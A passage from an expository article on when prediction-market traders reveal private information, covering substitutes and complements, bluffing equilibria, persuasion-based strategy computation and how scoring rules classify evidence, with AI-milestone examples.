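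In the noisy-test example, Alice's unreliable answer earns her 0.096. Revealing the rest of her signal earns her another 0.182 if she does it immediately, but only 0.121 if she waits until Bob has traded. The proof requires the strong definition because *P* can be any part of a signal, including a randomized part like Alice's unreliable answer.

Alice's better plan doesn't depend on how anyone reacts to it, because she collects her profit at once and leaves. That is why the first theorem can cover all Bayes-Nash equilibria.

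For the converse, Chen and Waggoner return to the three-trade game. If signals are not strong substitutes, then for some pair of signals *A* and *B*, revealing a certain part of *A* leaves *B* worth less than revealing all of *A* does. Suppose Alice has *A* and Bob has *B*. If Alice reveals only that part, Bob earns less than if she revealed everything, and since their total is fixed, she earns more. Honest reporting at her first trade is therefore not an equilibrium. In the split coin puzzle, Alice would reveal the first flip and keep her half of the puzzle for later.

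### Why complements come out late

To describe full delay, Chen and Waggoner order the traders by when each has their last chance to trade. Each trader after the first reveals nothing until the previous trader in that order has traded for the last time.

For example, Alice, Bob and Carol can each trade once a month in a market on whether a lab will reach a milestone by the end of the year. Alice's last trade is in March, Bob's is in June and Carol's is in December. Under full delay, Bob reveals nothing until Alice has made her last trade, and Carol reveals nothing until Bob has made his. The price therefore reflects at most Alice's signal until the end of March, and at most Alice's and Bob's until the end of June.

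Within those limits, a trader can choose when to reveal her signal. Gao and colleagues, who found this pattern for independent signals, divide the market into segments, one for each trader. Bob's segment runs from Alice's last trade to his own last trade. He will learn nothing new in that time, because Alice has left and Carol is withholding her signal, so he is indifferent between trading at the start and at the end. For anyone who relies on the price, the best equilibrium is the one in which each trader reveals her signal at the start of her segment, and the worst is the one in which everyone waits until their last trade.

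Every trader reports honestly at her last opportunity, so the price equals the pooled forecast by the close, even though the information arrives late. Signals enter the price in the order in which traders leave the market. If all three could trade until the last day of December, Bob's and Carol's signals could both stay hidden until that day.

The proof again works backwards, but this time the better plan is to do less. Suppose Alice reveals a part *P* of her signal before someone else has revealed information *O*. That part earns her

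*V*(*P*) − *V*(nothing).

If she keeps it to herself until the others have traded, it earns her

*V*(*P* and *O*) − *V*(*O*),

which is more if the signals are strict, strong complements. What she earns from the rest of her signal stays the same, because she reveals that after the others in either case. In the compute-and-method example, the unreliable answer earns Alice 0.091 before Bob's trade and would earn her 0.139 after it. The rest of her signal earns 0.361 either way. Holding back the first part therefore raises her total from 0.452 to 0.500.

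In this argument, Alice gives up a profit now because she expects Bob to reveal his signal later, even if her silence surprises him. In a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, Bob's plan could include a threat to leave the price alone unless Alice speaks first. If he carried it out, she would have only her own signal to trade on at the end and would earn 0.311 instead of 0.500. Bob would also give up his own profit, but if Alice never tests the threat, he loses nothing by making it, so the Bayes-Nash definition allows it. Chen and Waggoner therefore need the stronger concept of perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which excludes the threat because Bob must do what is best for him after any trade Alice makes.

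The argument for the fourth theorem resembles the one for the second, but it is less secure. If signals are not strong complements, then for some pair, Bob's signal is worth more after Alice reveals part of hers than after she reveals all of it. But Alice gains by revealing something early only if it would leave Bob's signal worth less than her silence would, and the failure of strong complements doesn't guarantee that she has such a thing to reveal. Suppose Bob's signal were worth 0.3 after silence, 0.5 after a hint and 0.4 after full disclosure. These signals would not be strong complements, yet Alice would still do best to say nothing. The converse clearly holds when Alice could reveal something that would leave Bob with less profit than her silence would, as with the noisy tests. The published proof doesn't cover the other cases.

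For traders to delay, each signal must also be private to one trader. If Bob also knew about the compute, Alice could not save that knowledge for the end, because he would trade on it himself. Chen and colleagues point out that if everyone has the same information, traders race to use it first.

### When a trade reveals the signal behind it

A trader can build on other people's information only if she can work it out from their trades. Chen and Waggoner call signals distinguishable if, for any group of them, two different sets of values always lead to different probabilities of the event. Someone who sees an honest report can then tell exactly which signal values produced it.

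The compute-and-method example violates this condition. The lab misses its milestone if it lacks the compute, the method or both, so three combinations of signals lead to a probability of 0, and an outsider who sees the price at 0 can't tell them apart. The sum for two traders still holds, because Alice can finish at the pooled forecast whichever signal she has. If she knows that the lab lacks the compute, she already knows the answer is no without Bob's signal. If she knows that it has the compute, Bob's trade to 0 or 50% shows her whether the method works.

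The two noisy tests also fail the condition as Chen and Waggoner state it, because one good and one bad result lead to a probability of 50% no matter which trader got which. Alice can still tell the two cases apart because she knows her own result. The tests meet the weaker requirement of the 2010 theorem by Chen and colleagues, so immediate revelation is still the only equilibrium of the three-trade game.

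Small changes would bring both examples within the general definition. If Alice's test were right 81% of the time and Bob's 80%, the two kinds of conflicting results would lead to probabilities of about 52% and 48%. In the compute and method example, every combination would lead to a different probability if the lab's chances were 98% with both, 3% with only the method, 2% with only the compute and 1% with neither. The two signals would still be independent, so Alice would reveal nothing in her first trade, by the theorem of Gao and colleagues.

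An ambiguous price can be a bigger problem in larger markets. In a two-person market, each trader has to infer only one other person's signal, but with ten traders, many combinations of good and bad news could produce a price of 50%, and a late trader may not be able to tell which one did. Chen and Waggoner suspect that a weaker condition would be enough for their theorems, but leave the question open.

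### The assumptions that carry the weight

The theorems assume that everyone starts from the same prior and knows the information structure. Suppose Alice can't tell whether Bob has seen her test report, run a separate test or learned something about the method. She doesn't know whether his trade will raise or lower the value of her signal, and the model excludes the possibility that she is wrong about this. The model also assumes that Bob knows her strategy well enough to recognize when her silence reveals nothing. Gao and colleagues cite a laboratory study by Jian and Sami suggesting that behavior depends heavily on whether participants reason about each other's information at all.

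Risk neutrality also matters, because the fixed sum is a sum of average profits. In the compute-and-method example, a cautious Alice would have even more reason to wait. If she has good news about the compute and trades first, she moves the price from 25% to 50%. She then gains 1 bit if the lab reaches its milestone and loses 0.585 bits if it doesn't. If she waits, she knows the answer by the time she trades and can't lose. With noisy tests, she can lose money whether she trades first or last, so the effect of caution is harder to predict.

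The last major assumption is a fixed order of trading that everyone knows in advance. Both proofs work backwards from the final trade, so they need a trade that is known to be final. On a real exchange, people choose when to trade, and Gao and colleagues consider what traders with independent signals would do if they had that choice. Their results suggest that with *n* opportunities to trade and a smaller number *m* of traders, nobody would reveal anything in the first *n* − *m* rounds. Five traders with a hundred opportunities would reveal nothing in the first 95. After that, the outcome would depend on how the market handled several trades submitted at once.

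*Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion* (2020) notes that solutions to the Alice-Bob-Alice game have tended to extend directly to games with many traders when all traders reveal their information immediately or all delay. But when signals are neither substitutes nor complements, even adding a second trade for Bob may require new methods.

Finally, in all these models traders receive their signals before the market opens, and the signals stay private until their owners trade on them. An engineer who knows that a training run has finished can't count on that, because a colleague may leak the news or the company may announce it. Chen and colleagues mention that a trader who is unsure how long her information will stay private may care less about later profits, though they don't build this into their model. This risk would weaken the case for waiting. In the compute-and-method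 example, Alice earns 0.311 by trading immediately or 0.500 by waiting. She would do better to trade immediately if there were more than about a 38% chance that her news would become public before her last trade and leave her with nothing.

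## When traders reveal part of what they know, or mislead

Most information structures are neither strong substitutes nor strong complements, and for these the four theorems don't determine what Alice will do with her first trade. She may do best by revealing only part of what she knows, and sometimes by pushing the price in the wrong direction.

### A yes-or-no signal that Alice should blur

*Optimizing Bayesian Information Revelation Strategy in Prediction Markets* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) gives an example in which Alice and Bob each have either good or bad news about an event with a 45% chance of happening. The table shows the pooled forecast for each combination.

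| | Bob has good news | Bob has bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Alice has good news | 70% | 83% |
| Alice has bad news | 70% | 9% |

If Alice has bad news, the probability is 70% or 9% depending on Bob's signal, so the signal is worth 0.240 bits to him. If she has good news, his signal hardly changes the probability and is worth only 0.012 bits.

Alice's best plan is to raise the price whenever she has good news and, when she has bad news, to lower it 82% of the time and raise it 18% of the time. (Kong and Schoenebeck attach the 18% to her good news, but the probabilities they list give the plan described here.) Bob knows the plan, so a rise makes him less confident that her news is good than it would if she were always honest. She therefore raises the price to 64%, compared with 73% if she were always honest.

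| What Alice's first trade reveals | Bob's expected profit, in bits | Alice's expected profit, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.142 | 0.183 |
| Nothing | 0.153 | 0.171 |
| Part of her signal, as above | 0.123 | 0.202 |

The plan works because Bob profits mainly when he is sure that Alice has bad news. She sometimes raises the price despite having bad news, which cuts the share of cases in which he is sure from 57% to 47%, but makes his signal slightly more valuable after a rise (0.021 bits instead of 0.012).

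Kong and Schoenebeck also give one example in which Alice should reveal nothing and another in which she should reveal everything. Her signal has only two values in all three examples, so the differences come entirely from the probabilities.

### Alice's first trade as persuasion

In Bayesian persuasion, a model the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011, a sender decides in advance how her messages will depend on what she learns. A receiver who knows this rule hears the message and acts. *Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion*, by Anunrojwong and colleagues, shows that Alice faces this kind of problem.

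The receiver is an imaginary decision-maker whose choices match the scoring rule, like the commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella. Bob's expected profit is how much this person's decision improves, on average, when she learns Bob's signal as well as Alice's message. Alice and Bob split a fixed total expected profit, so Alice wants the message that makes this improvement as small as possible.

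For a yes-or-no signal, we can graph the problem. The horizontal axis is the probability that Alice has good news, judged only from her first trade. The height of the curve is Bob's expected profit at that probability. In the example above, the probability starts at 43%. Alice's trade will move it, but the possible new values must average to 43%. If she uses two prices, we can mark the two points on the curve and join them with a straight line. Bob's average profit is the height of that line at 43%.

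Alice therefore wants the lowest such line. The lowest height she can reach is on the curve's lower convex envelope, the shape of a string pulled tight underneath the curve from one end to the other.

- With the two noisy tests, the curve is a hump, 0.278 high in the middle and 0.182 at each end. The string runs straight from end to end, so Alice should reveal everything.
- With compute and method, the curve sags. It rises from 0 when Alice certainly has bad news to 0.311 at even odds and 1 when she certainly has good news. The string lies along the curve, and any line between two points on it is higher, so Alice should reveal nothing.
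- In Kong and Schoenebeck's example, the curve starts at 0.240, passes through 0.153 at the starting point of 43%, falls to zero at about 93% and ends at 0.012. The string runs straight from the left end to a point at about 81%, and its height at 43% is 0.123. Alice's lower price tells Bob that she certainly has bad news, and her higher price tells him that she has good news with probability 81%.

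Alice never needs more than two messages when her signal has two values, because a straight piece of string has only two endpoints. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that in general she needs no more messages than her signal has values. Choosing how much to use each message from a long list of possible ones is a linear program. It has one constraint for each signal value, because Alice's chances of sending the various messages must add up to 100% whatever she has learned. Such a program always has a best solution that uses no more messages than there are constraints.

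### Computing the best plan

With this result, Kong and Schoenebeck can find a plan as close to the best as they like. They list candidate messages on a fine grid and use the linear program to choose among them. If probabilities go up in steps of 1%, there are about 10,000 candidates when Alice's signal has two values and about 10 billion when it has five, so the method is practical only for signals with few values. Before their paper, nobody had a general method even for signals with two values.

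Anunrojwong and colleagues extend this by simplifying the computation when Alice's signal has few possible values and making it work for almost any reasonable scoring rule. They also find near-best plans when Alice's signal has many values, as long as the event has few possible outcomes and Bob's signal has few values. This could apply to a yes-or-no question about AI on which Alice has detailed information and Bob has heard only whether one test went well.

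The best plan can be computed exactly if Bob's signal has few values and the function *G* consists of a limited number of straight pieces. The same calculation tests whether two signals are strong substitutes, strong complements or neither. It doesn't apply directly to the logarithmic score, whose *G* is curved everywhere. Whether a fast method exists for all information structures remains open, and nobody has proved that the problem is intractable.

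### Whether Alice would keep to the plan

Kong and Schoenebeck assume that Alice commits to her plan before she sees her signal, and that Bob knows the plan. They defend this by supposing the game is repeated, since people who keep losing money to a liar will eventually learn to read her trades. This defense is less convincing for a single question about when a lab will reach a milestone, where Bob may have no earlier trades of Alice's to learn from.

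Anunrojwong and colleagues prove that the commitment isn't essential. For any small margin of error, the ordinary market has an approximate perfect Bayesian equilibrium in which Alice's play is within that margin of her best committed plan. In such an equilibrium, nobody could gain more than the margin by doing something else.

We can see why from the case where Alice has bad news. If Bob trusted every price rise, she could expect to earn about 0.80 bits by raising the price and correcting it later, compared with 0.14 by lowering it honestly. She would then raise it every time, and Bob would stop trusting her. When she raises it 18% of the time, Bob's caution reduces her expected profit from doing so to about 0.14 bits. Both choices then earn her about the same, so she would gain almost nothing by raising the price more or less often.

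The margin of error is needed partly because Alice must be able to infer Bob's signal from his trade. In the proof, Bob encodes his signal in the distant decimal places of his forecast, which barely lowers his expected payoff. Kong and Schoenebeck address a related difficulty in the exclusive-or example, where the question is whether two coin flips differ. If Alice says nothing, Bob has no reason to move the price from 50%, so she learns nothing from him and neither of them earns anything. But if she announces a very unreliable hint about her flip, Bob moves the price very slightly. She can tell from that move what his flip was, and she earns almost the whole bit.

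### When bluffing pays

In Kong and Schoenebeck's example, Alice bluffs by raising the price in 18% of the cases where she has bad news. A bluff has to be unpredictable to work. If Alice always raised the price on bad news and lowered it on good news, Bob would infer bad news from a rise and good news from a fall.

Chen and colleagues (2007) construct an equilibrium with bluffing. Alice and Bob each see one coin flip, and the market asks whether both coins came up heads. With fair coins, the price starts at 25%, and the information structure is the same as with compute and method. Suppose Alice sees tails but raises the price to 50%, as she would if she had seen heads. If Bob trusts her and has seen heads himself, he moves the price to 100%. Alice knows the answer is no, so she moves it to 0. Under the logarithmic score, she can win an unlimited amount from him this way, so honest trading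 can't be an equilibrium.

They then restrict Alice's first trade to two options: reporting honestly or acting as if she had heads. Under their formula for fair coins, she chooses the second option one-third of the time, whatever she saw. After a rise to 50%, Bob therefore moves the market only to 75% when he has heads. If Alice has tails, an honest trade to 0 earns her 0.415 bits. A bluff first loses her 0.585 bits, then earns her 2 bits in the half of cases where Bob has heads, so her average gain is also 0.415 bits.

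However, the restriction prevents Alice from leaving the price alone. She expects to earn 0.415 bits by bluffing in this equilibrium, which is more than the 0.311 she would earn by being honest but less than the 0.500 she would earn if she could stay silent and wait. The advantage of silence fits the later result of Gao and colleagues that she reveals nothing when the signals are independent.

The restriction also makes her bluff easier to exploit than it needs to be. When she posts 50%, the event happens only 37.5% of the time, so Bob could make money by correcting the price without using his own coin. In 2010, Chen and colleagues proved that Alice's best first price is always right on average. In Kong and Schoenebeck's example, the event happens in 64% of the cases in which she posts 64%, so Bob can't profit merely by correcting her prices, even though he knows that she sometimes bluffs.

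Bluffing isn't always profitable. If the signals are conditionally independent, honest trading is the only equilibrium. Chen and colleagues add a variation on the coin game in which Bob has a 50% chance of seeing Alice's coin and otherwise sees nothing. Here Alice should reveal her coin at once. With fair coins, her information is worth 0.311 bits if she trades first, but waiting would halve her expected profit because half the time Bob would use the information before her.

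Rahul Sami, who studied the problem with Stanko Dimitrov at the University of Michigan, thought bluffing could be profitable quite widely, according to The University Record's *Bluffing could be common in prediction markets, study shows*. That is plausible where traders take prices at face value, but Alice can bluff only some of the time against someone who understands the game. Gao and colleagues report that traders in Jian and Sami's laboratory experiment behaved as the theory predicts when they knew the order of trading.

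In some markets, even a trader who doesn't bluff may reveal only part of what she believes. Chen and colleagues analyze a dynamic parimutuel market, in which the winners split all the money bet, and later purchases of the winning contract reduce the payout on each earlier share. Suppose the price starts at 50% and Alice thinks the event is 80% likely, but she expects someone who knows the answer to trade after her. She moves the price only to 64%. If she thought the event was less than about 71% likely, she wouldn't trade at all.

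### Two facts about one lab

One person may hold information of both kinds. Suppose a lab will release its new model by the end of June only if the model passes a safety test, the lab has enough computing capacity to serve it, and the engineers fix a serious fault. Each condition has a 50% chance of being met, independently of the others, so the price starts at 12.5%.

Alice knows the test result and whether the lab has the capacity. Bob will also know the test result by the time he trades, and only he knows whether the engineers have fixed the fault. They trade in the usual order, under the logarithmic score.

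| What Alice's first trade reveals | Bob's expected profit, in bits | Alice's expected profit, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Only the test result | 0.156 | 0.388 |
| Both facts | 0.250 | 0.294 |
| Nothing | 0.294 | 0.250 |
| Only the capacity | 0.406 | 0.138 |

Alice does best by revealing the test result and keeping what she knows about the capacity to herself. She moves the price to 25% if the model passed and to 0 if it failed. If she waited, Bob would take that profit by trading on the same news. After a pass, Bob moves the price to 50% if the engineers have fixed the fault and to 0 if they haven't. If the price reaches 50%, Alice can use what she knows about the capacity to settle the question and earn a full bit.

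No partial or randomized plan does better. Let *T* be the test result, *F* the state of the fault, *M* the message in Alice's first trade and *W* the outcome. Bob's expected profit is

*I*(*T*; *W* | *M*) + *I*(*F*; *W* | *M*, *T*).

The first term can't be negative, and it is zero if Alice reveals the test result. The second term can't be less than *I*(*F*; *W* | *T*), because the state of the fault is independent of everything Alice knows. The second term equals that minimum if she reveals nothing about the capacity. Revealing only the test result therefore minimizes both terms.

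An outsider would see the price respond quickly to the safety test and might conclude that the market was up to date, even though the price would not yet reflect the news about capacity.

The result depends on how likely Bob is to hear about the test. If he had no chance of hearing, all three facts would be complements and Alice would hold back both of hers. If she can't tell whether he has heard, she earns more by revealing the test result than by staying silent when his chance of hearing is above about 11%.

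## Which kinds of evidence are substitutes and which are complements

Checking directly whether evidence meets the definitions requires the joint distribution of the outcome and all the signals, which nobody has for a real question about AI. But two broad classes of evidence are easier to recognize, and under the logarithmic score, one always consists of substitutes and the other of complements.

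### Evidence about the same fact

Under the logarithmic score, conditionally independent signals are always strong substitutes. Chen and Waggoner prove this in a few lines using entropy. Let *W* be the outcome, *B* Bob's signal, and *P* whatever part of Alice's signal someone already knows. Bob's signal is worth the uncertainty about the outcome that it removes. Mutual information is symmetric, so this equals the uncertainty about Bob's signal that the outcome would remove:

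*H*(*B* | *P*) − *H*(*B* | *P*, *W*),

where *H* is entropy. Once someone knows the outcome, Alice's signal doesn't help her predict Bob's, so the second term is just *H*(*B* | *W*), however much *P* reveals. The first term can only fall as *P* reveals more, so the value of Bob's signal can only fall too.

With the two noisy tests, the second term is always 0.722 bits. The first is 1 bit for someone who knows nothing, 0.966 for someone who has Alice's unreliable answer, and 0.904 for someone who has her full result. Subtracting gives the familiar values of 0.278, 0.244 and 0.182. Bob's signal loses value only because it becomes easier to predict, and this is true for any prior, even for long shots.

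### Separate ingredients of an outcome

Signals that are independent before anyone knows the outcome are strong complements under the logarithmic and quadratic scores. Chen and Waggoner prove this by comparing how far beliefs move, and we can follow their proof in the compute-and-method example.

Suppose Bob reports that the method works. Someone who knows nothing about the compute moves from 25% to 50%. Had she known about the compute, she would have either stayed at 0% or moved from 50% to 100%. The average move is 25 points in both cases, but the quadratic score squares each move before averaging. This gives 625 without knowledge of the compute and 1,250, the average of 0 and 2,500, with it. Bob's news is therefore worth twice as much, on average, to someone who already knows about the compute. The same is true if he reports that the method failed.

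The averaging works because the signals are independent. News about the method doesn't change the chance that the lab has the compute, so both cases keep their equal weights. The same argument holds for any score whose divergence is jointly convex, meaning that the distance between two averages is never greater than the average of the distances.

Some authors, such as Kong and Schoenebeck, define substitutes as conditionally independent signals and complements as independent ones. Many signals are neither, but broader definitions still classify some of them as substitutes or complements.

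Independent signals are not complements under every scoring rule. In Chen and Waggoner's counterexample, the outcome is the OR of two fair coin flips. For example, a contract might pay $1 if at least one of two labs succeeds, where each has an independent 50% chance. Alice knows whether one lab will succeed, and Bob knows whether the other will. Under the logarithmic score, the first signal is worth 0.311 bits and the second adds 0.500. These are the same values as for compute and method, because the question of whether both labs will fail has the same structure.

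An investor can either buy one of these contracts for 75 cents or do nothing. Without any news, she expects to break even.

- Alice's signal is worth 12.5 cents to her. Half the time it tells her that the first lab has succeeded, and she buys and makes 25 cents.
- Bob's signal then adds only 6.25 cents. It helps her only if Alice's lab has failed and Bob's has succeeded, which happens a quarter of the time.

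The signals are substitutes for her because she gains nothing from learning that the probability is below 75%. Bad news from Alice and then from Bob changes her beliefs a lot but never changes what she does.

### Strong priors

The quadratic score can also turn conditionally independent signals into complements, as in the earlier example with a prior of 90% and two tests that are each right 80% of the time. One bad result leaves the probability above 50%, but two bring it below. Two bad results occur only 10% of the time, but they account for 85% of the tests' combined value under the quadratic score, compared with 65% under the logarithmic score.

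With a weaker prior, the two scores give the same result. For these tests, the signals are substitutes under the quadratic score if the prior is between about 14% and 86%, and complements if it is more extreme.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger example. One patient in a thousand has a disease. A doctor and an AI system each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't, and their errors are independent. One flag raises the probability of disease from 0.1% to only 6.5%, but two raise it to 83.1%. If doctors treat only patients who probably have the disease, the two opinions are valuable together even though either alone is nearly worthless.

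Whether two opinions are substitutes or complements for a trader depends on the scoring rule. Under the quadratic score, the second opinion is worth about eight times as much as the first, so they are complements. Under the logarithmic score, it is worth about 20% less, so they are substitutes. The difference arises because a move from 0.1% to 6.5% is only about six points under the quadratic score, while the logarithmic score heavily rewards making an event 65 times as likely. A contract on an AI milestone arriving within a few months may also trade at a very low price. Traders with separate evidence that the milestone is about to arrive would hurry to trade under the logarithmic score and might wait under the quadratic score.

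### What holds under every rule

Signals can be moderate substitutes in every decision problem only if each alone reveals everything they reveal together, so this kind of reversal can happen with any other pair. Chen and Waggoner prove this by constructing a decision in which no single signal can change the best action but several together can. The company that would launch its product only above 90% faced such a decision.

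Some signals, however, are complements under every scoring rule. The standard example is the exclusive-or, where Alice and Bob each see one fair coin flip and the question is whether the two flips differ. A forecaster who has only partial information about Alice's flip has to forecast 50%. If she thinks Alice's coin is heads with probability *q*, learning Bob's flip moves her forecast to either *q* or 1 − *q*. The more she knows about Alice's coin, the further these are from 50%. A wider spread is worth at least as much on any U-shaped curve, so no scoring rule can make Bob's signal less valuable as she learns more about Alice's.

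Chen and Waggoner also give a condition that is easy to check for two signals and a yes-or-no outcome. The signals are complements under every rule if neither alone can move the probability by more than some distance and both together always move it at least twice that far.

In the Harvard undergraduate thesis *Structure and Design of Informational Substitutes*, Anunrojwong (2018) asks which other signals have this property. If each signal has two values, every combination of values is possible, and the signals together determine the outcome, then the property holds only when the outcome is the exclusive-or of the signals or its opposite. The coins don't have to be fair. The property also holds if the exclusive-or matches the outcome only with some fixed probability.

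Ruling out a combination can create other cases. In the compute-and-method example, suppose everyone knows that the lab is missing at most one of the two, and the three remaining combinations are equally likely. The price starts at 33%. Under the logarithmic score, the first signal is worth 0.252 bits and the second adds 0.667, and the two are complements under every other rule as well. (Anunrojwong's text calls this pair substitutes, but the inequality in the thesis shows that they are complements.)

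Few forecasting questions are exact exclusive-ors, because most inside information is informative even on its own. So for most signals, whether they are substitutes or complements depends on how the market pays traders.

### Forecasting a date

When a question is about the year a milestone will arrive, rather than whether it will arrive by a deadline, a forecaster can answer with a bell curve, described by a mean and a variance. Anunrojwong analyzes the value of information for such forecasts under several scoring rules. Under the rules in the table below, the expected score depends only on the variance, so we can find a signal's value from how much it narrows the curve.

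Two people with information about a date might each have a noisy estimate of the whole date, with independent errors. Or the wait might consist of stages, such as training a model and then reviewing it, and each person might know how long one stage will take.

When you combine independent estimates, each one increases the precision (1 divided by the variance) by a fixed amount. When the total is a sum of stages, knowing the length of one stage removes that stage's variance from the total.

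Suppose a release date has a standard deviation of 5.2 months, for a variance of 27. Two estimates with independent errors, each also with a variance of 27, would reduce the variance to 13.5 and then to 9. Suppose instead that the wait consists of two stages and a delay nobody can foresee, all independent and each with a variance of 9. Learning the length of one stage reduces the variance to 18, and learning the other reduces it to 9.

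| Score | First estimate | Second estimate | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, in bits | 0.500 | 0.292 | 0.292 | 0.500 |
| Squared error, in months squared | 13.5 | 4.5 | 9 | 9 |
| Absolute error, in months | 1.21 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.99 |

Estimates of the whole date are substitutes under all three scores. Evidence about separate stages is complementary under the logarithmic score and absolute error. Under squared error it is on the border between substitutes and complements, because learning about one stage reduces the variance by the same amount whether or not the other is known. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, score forecasts of quantities by squared error and count evidence about the parts of such a sum as substitutes.

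Estimates with independent errors can still be complements under other scoring rules. Anunrojwong considers a family of scores in which the expected score is the integral of the forecast's probability density raised to a power α. The quadratic score has α = 2, and the logarithmic score is the limit as α approaches 1. For a bell-curve forecast, the expected score is proportional to precision raised to the power (α − 1)/2.

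- If α is less than 3, each further unit of precision is worth less than the last, so the estimates are substitutes.
- If α is exactly 3, every unit is worth the same.
- If α is greater than 3, each further unit is worth more, so the estimates are complements. With α = 5, the score grows with the square of precision. In the example, precision doubles and then triples, so the score rises from 1 to 4 and then to 9.

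Something similar happens when forecasters report only a mean. Anunrojwong considers scores whose expected value grows as a power λ of the reported mean, and finds that the estimates are always substitutes only if λ is at most 2. If λ = 4, the mean is measured from its prior value, and two estimates are very noisy compared with the prior, the second estimate is worth about three times as much as the first. As with strong priors, the score gives a lot of weight to rare large changes, which usually require two pieces of evidence.

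According to the thesis, a wide range of standard scoring rules produce complements. But the logarithmic, quadratic, squared-error and absolute-error rules all make independent estimates of a date substitutes, so complements should rarely be a problem in practice. Simulations in the thesis suggest that the squared-error result also holds for distributions with fatter tails than the bell curve. It can fail if errors go in only one direction, as they might if schedules slip but never move earlier.

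### From a date to a deadline

Most markets offer yes-or-no contracts with deadlines rather than contracts on the year a milestone arrives, and this can change whether the same pieces of evidence are substitutes or complements. Suppose people's beliefs about a milestone center on the start of 2040 with a standard deviation of 5 years, and two forecasters each have an independent estimate with a standard error of 10 years. If forecasts of the year are scored by squared error, the first estimate reduces the variance by 5 and the second by only 3.3, so the estimates are substitutes.

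A contract on whether the milestone will arrive before mid-2028 would start at about 1%. For this contract, the second forecaster's estimate is worth about 30% more than the first under the quadratic score, so the two estimates become complements. Under the logarithmic score, the second is still worth about 30% less, so they remain substitutes.

The theorem on conditional independence doesn't guarantee the logarithmic result in this example, because the two estimates are independent given the milestone's exact date, but not given only that it came after the deadline. If someone knew only that, an estimate of 2050 from one forecaster would make her expect a later estimate from the other. The dependence here is too weak to make the estimates complements.

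### When the stages are related

Stages may not be independent either. A lab that is slow to train a model may also be slow to review it. Anunrojwong points out that this makes the signals more like substitutes, because someone who knows the length of one stage can partly predict the other. The formula printed in the thesis leaves out this prediction. With it included, and with two stages of equal variance σ², a correlation of ρ between them and an unforeseeable delay of variance *d*, the signals are substitutes under the logarithmic score if

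(1 − ρ)²(1 + ρ)σ² ≤ 2ρ*d*.

In the example above, σ² and *d* are both 9, and the signals become substitutes when the correlation exceeds about 0.31. If the unforeseeable delay had a variance of 1, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.70. Under squared error, any positive correlation makes them substitutes.

Forecasting the year of an event can therefore lead traders either to hurry or to wait, depending on what each of them knows. Two analysts who have each estimated the total time should hurry to trade. Under the logarithmic score, an engineer who knows when training will finish and a lawyer who knows how long approval will take have a reason to wait for each other to trade, unless delays in training usually come with delays in approval.

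### Shared sources and correlated errors

Conditional independence given the outcome is sufficient, but not necessary, for signals to be substitutes under the logarithmic score. Suppose Alice and Bob have both read the same leaked report, which is right 80% of the time. Their signals are substitutes, because a second copy of the report adds no information for anyone who has seen the first. But they are not conditionally independent, because someone who knows the outcome could learn from Alice whether the report was wrong, and would then know whether Bob's information was wrong too.

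Amin and colleagues model the cases in between by having two sources each average some of the clues in a common pool. The overlap is the share of one source's clues that the other also has. They prove that the more the sources overlap, the less the second is worth to someone who has the first. In the date example, the second estimate is worth 0.292 bits if the two analysts used separate clues, 0.111 if they shared half, and nothing if they shared them all.

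This assumes traders know about the overlap. Amin and colleagues also study people who treat overlapping sources as independent, a mistake called correlation neglect. Suppose the leaked report predicts success and Alice has moved the price from 50% to 80%. If Bob treats his copy of the report as separate evidence, he moves the price to 94%. The true probability is still 80%, so he can expect to lose about 0.17 bits.

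Two analysts' estimates can be complements if their errors are negatively correlated. The errors then tend to cancel out, so the second estimate can be worth more than the first. In the date example, this happens under the logarithmic score when the correlation is below −1/3.

One person may also know something about the quality of another's source. Suppose the leaked report has a 60% chance of being genuine, in which case it is correct, and is otherwise a forgery that is right half the time. Overall, it is right 80% of the time. Alice has read it, and Bob knows only whether it is genuine. Bob's signal alone gives no information about the outcome, but it adds 0.322 bits for someone who has read the report, more than the 0.278 bits the report provides alone. Bob therefore has an incentive to let Alice trade first.

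### A test for any two signals

Under the logarithmic score, two questions are enough to classify a pair of whole signals.

1. Before you know the outcome, how much would Alice's signal help you guess Bob's?
2. If you already knew the outcome, how much would Alice's signal help you guess Bob's?

Two signals are substitutes if knowing one helps you guess the other more before you know the outcome than after, and complements if it helps more after. This follows from the formula for Alice's gain from going first, when that help is measured in bits.

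Two signals are substitutes if one helps you less in guessing the other once you know the outcome, and complements if it helps you more. If Alice and Bob have read the same leaked report, her copy tells you exactly what his says. Once you know the outcome, you can already guess what his says with 80% accuracy, so her copy helps less and the signals are substitutes. If Bob instead knows only whether the report is genuine, what Alice has read helps you guess what he knows only once you know the outcome. A report that turned out to be wrong must be a forgery, so these signals are complements.

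If a signal has several parts, the questions apply to each part separately, since a trader can reveal one part and withhold another. If the market uses a different score, it also matters how far one signal could move the price compared with both, especially if the price is already close to 0 or 100%. If the price would move very far only with both signals, they may be complements even if they pass the test for substitutes.

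## Whether the price ever reaches the pooled forecast, and how uninformed traders change the pace

The timing results so far mostly concern markets that close at the pooled forecast. But traders can report honestly and still leave the price different from that forecast, so whether the price comes to reflect all their information is a separate question from when it does. In the compute-and-method example, the price reflects all the information, but late. The prices of other contracts can reach a wrong value almost immediately and stay there.

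### Agreement without information

In the exclusive-or example, Alice and Bob each see their own coin flip, and the question is whether the two flips differ. Each honestly reports 50% whichever side came up, so neither learns anything from the other. They could repeat these reports forever, although together they know the answer. Kong and Schoenebeck call this a false consensus.

*Designing Informative Securities* (Chen, Ruberry and Wortman Vaughan, 2012) describes a more lifelike case. A contract pays $1 if a certain candidate becomes president. A caucus-goer in Iowa knows only whether the candidate will win there, and an analyst in Washington knows only whether the Iowa and general election results will match. If all four combinations of these facts are equally likely, both traders value the contract at 50 cents whatever their information shows. A second contract, on the Iowa result, would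 let the caucus-goer reveal what the analyst needs to know.

This consensus depends on exact symmetry. Suppose everyone gives the candidate a 60% chance of winning Iowa. The contract still opens at 50 cents, but an analyst who knows that the results will match moves it to 60 cents, and one who knows that they won't moves it to 40. The caucus-goer can tell from either move whether the results will match, and so can work out what the contract will pay. Strategic traders can also break the symmetry themselves, as Alice does when she gives a very unreliable hint about her coin.

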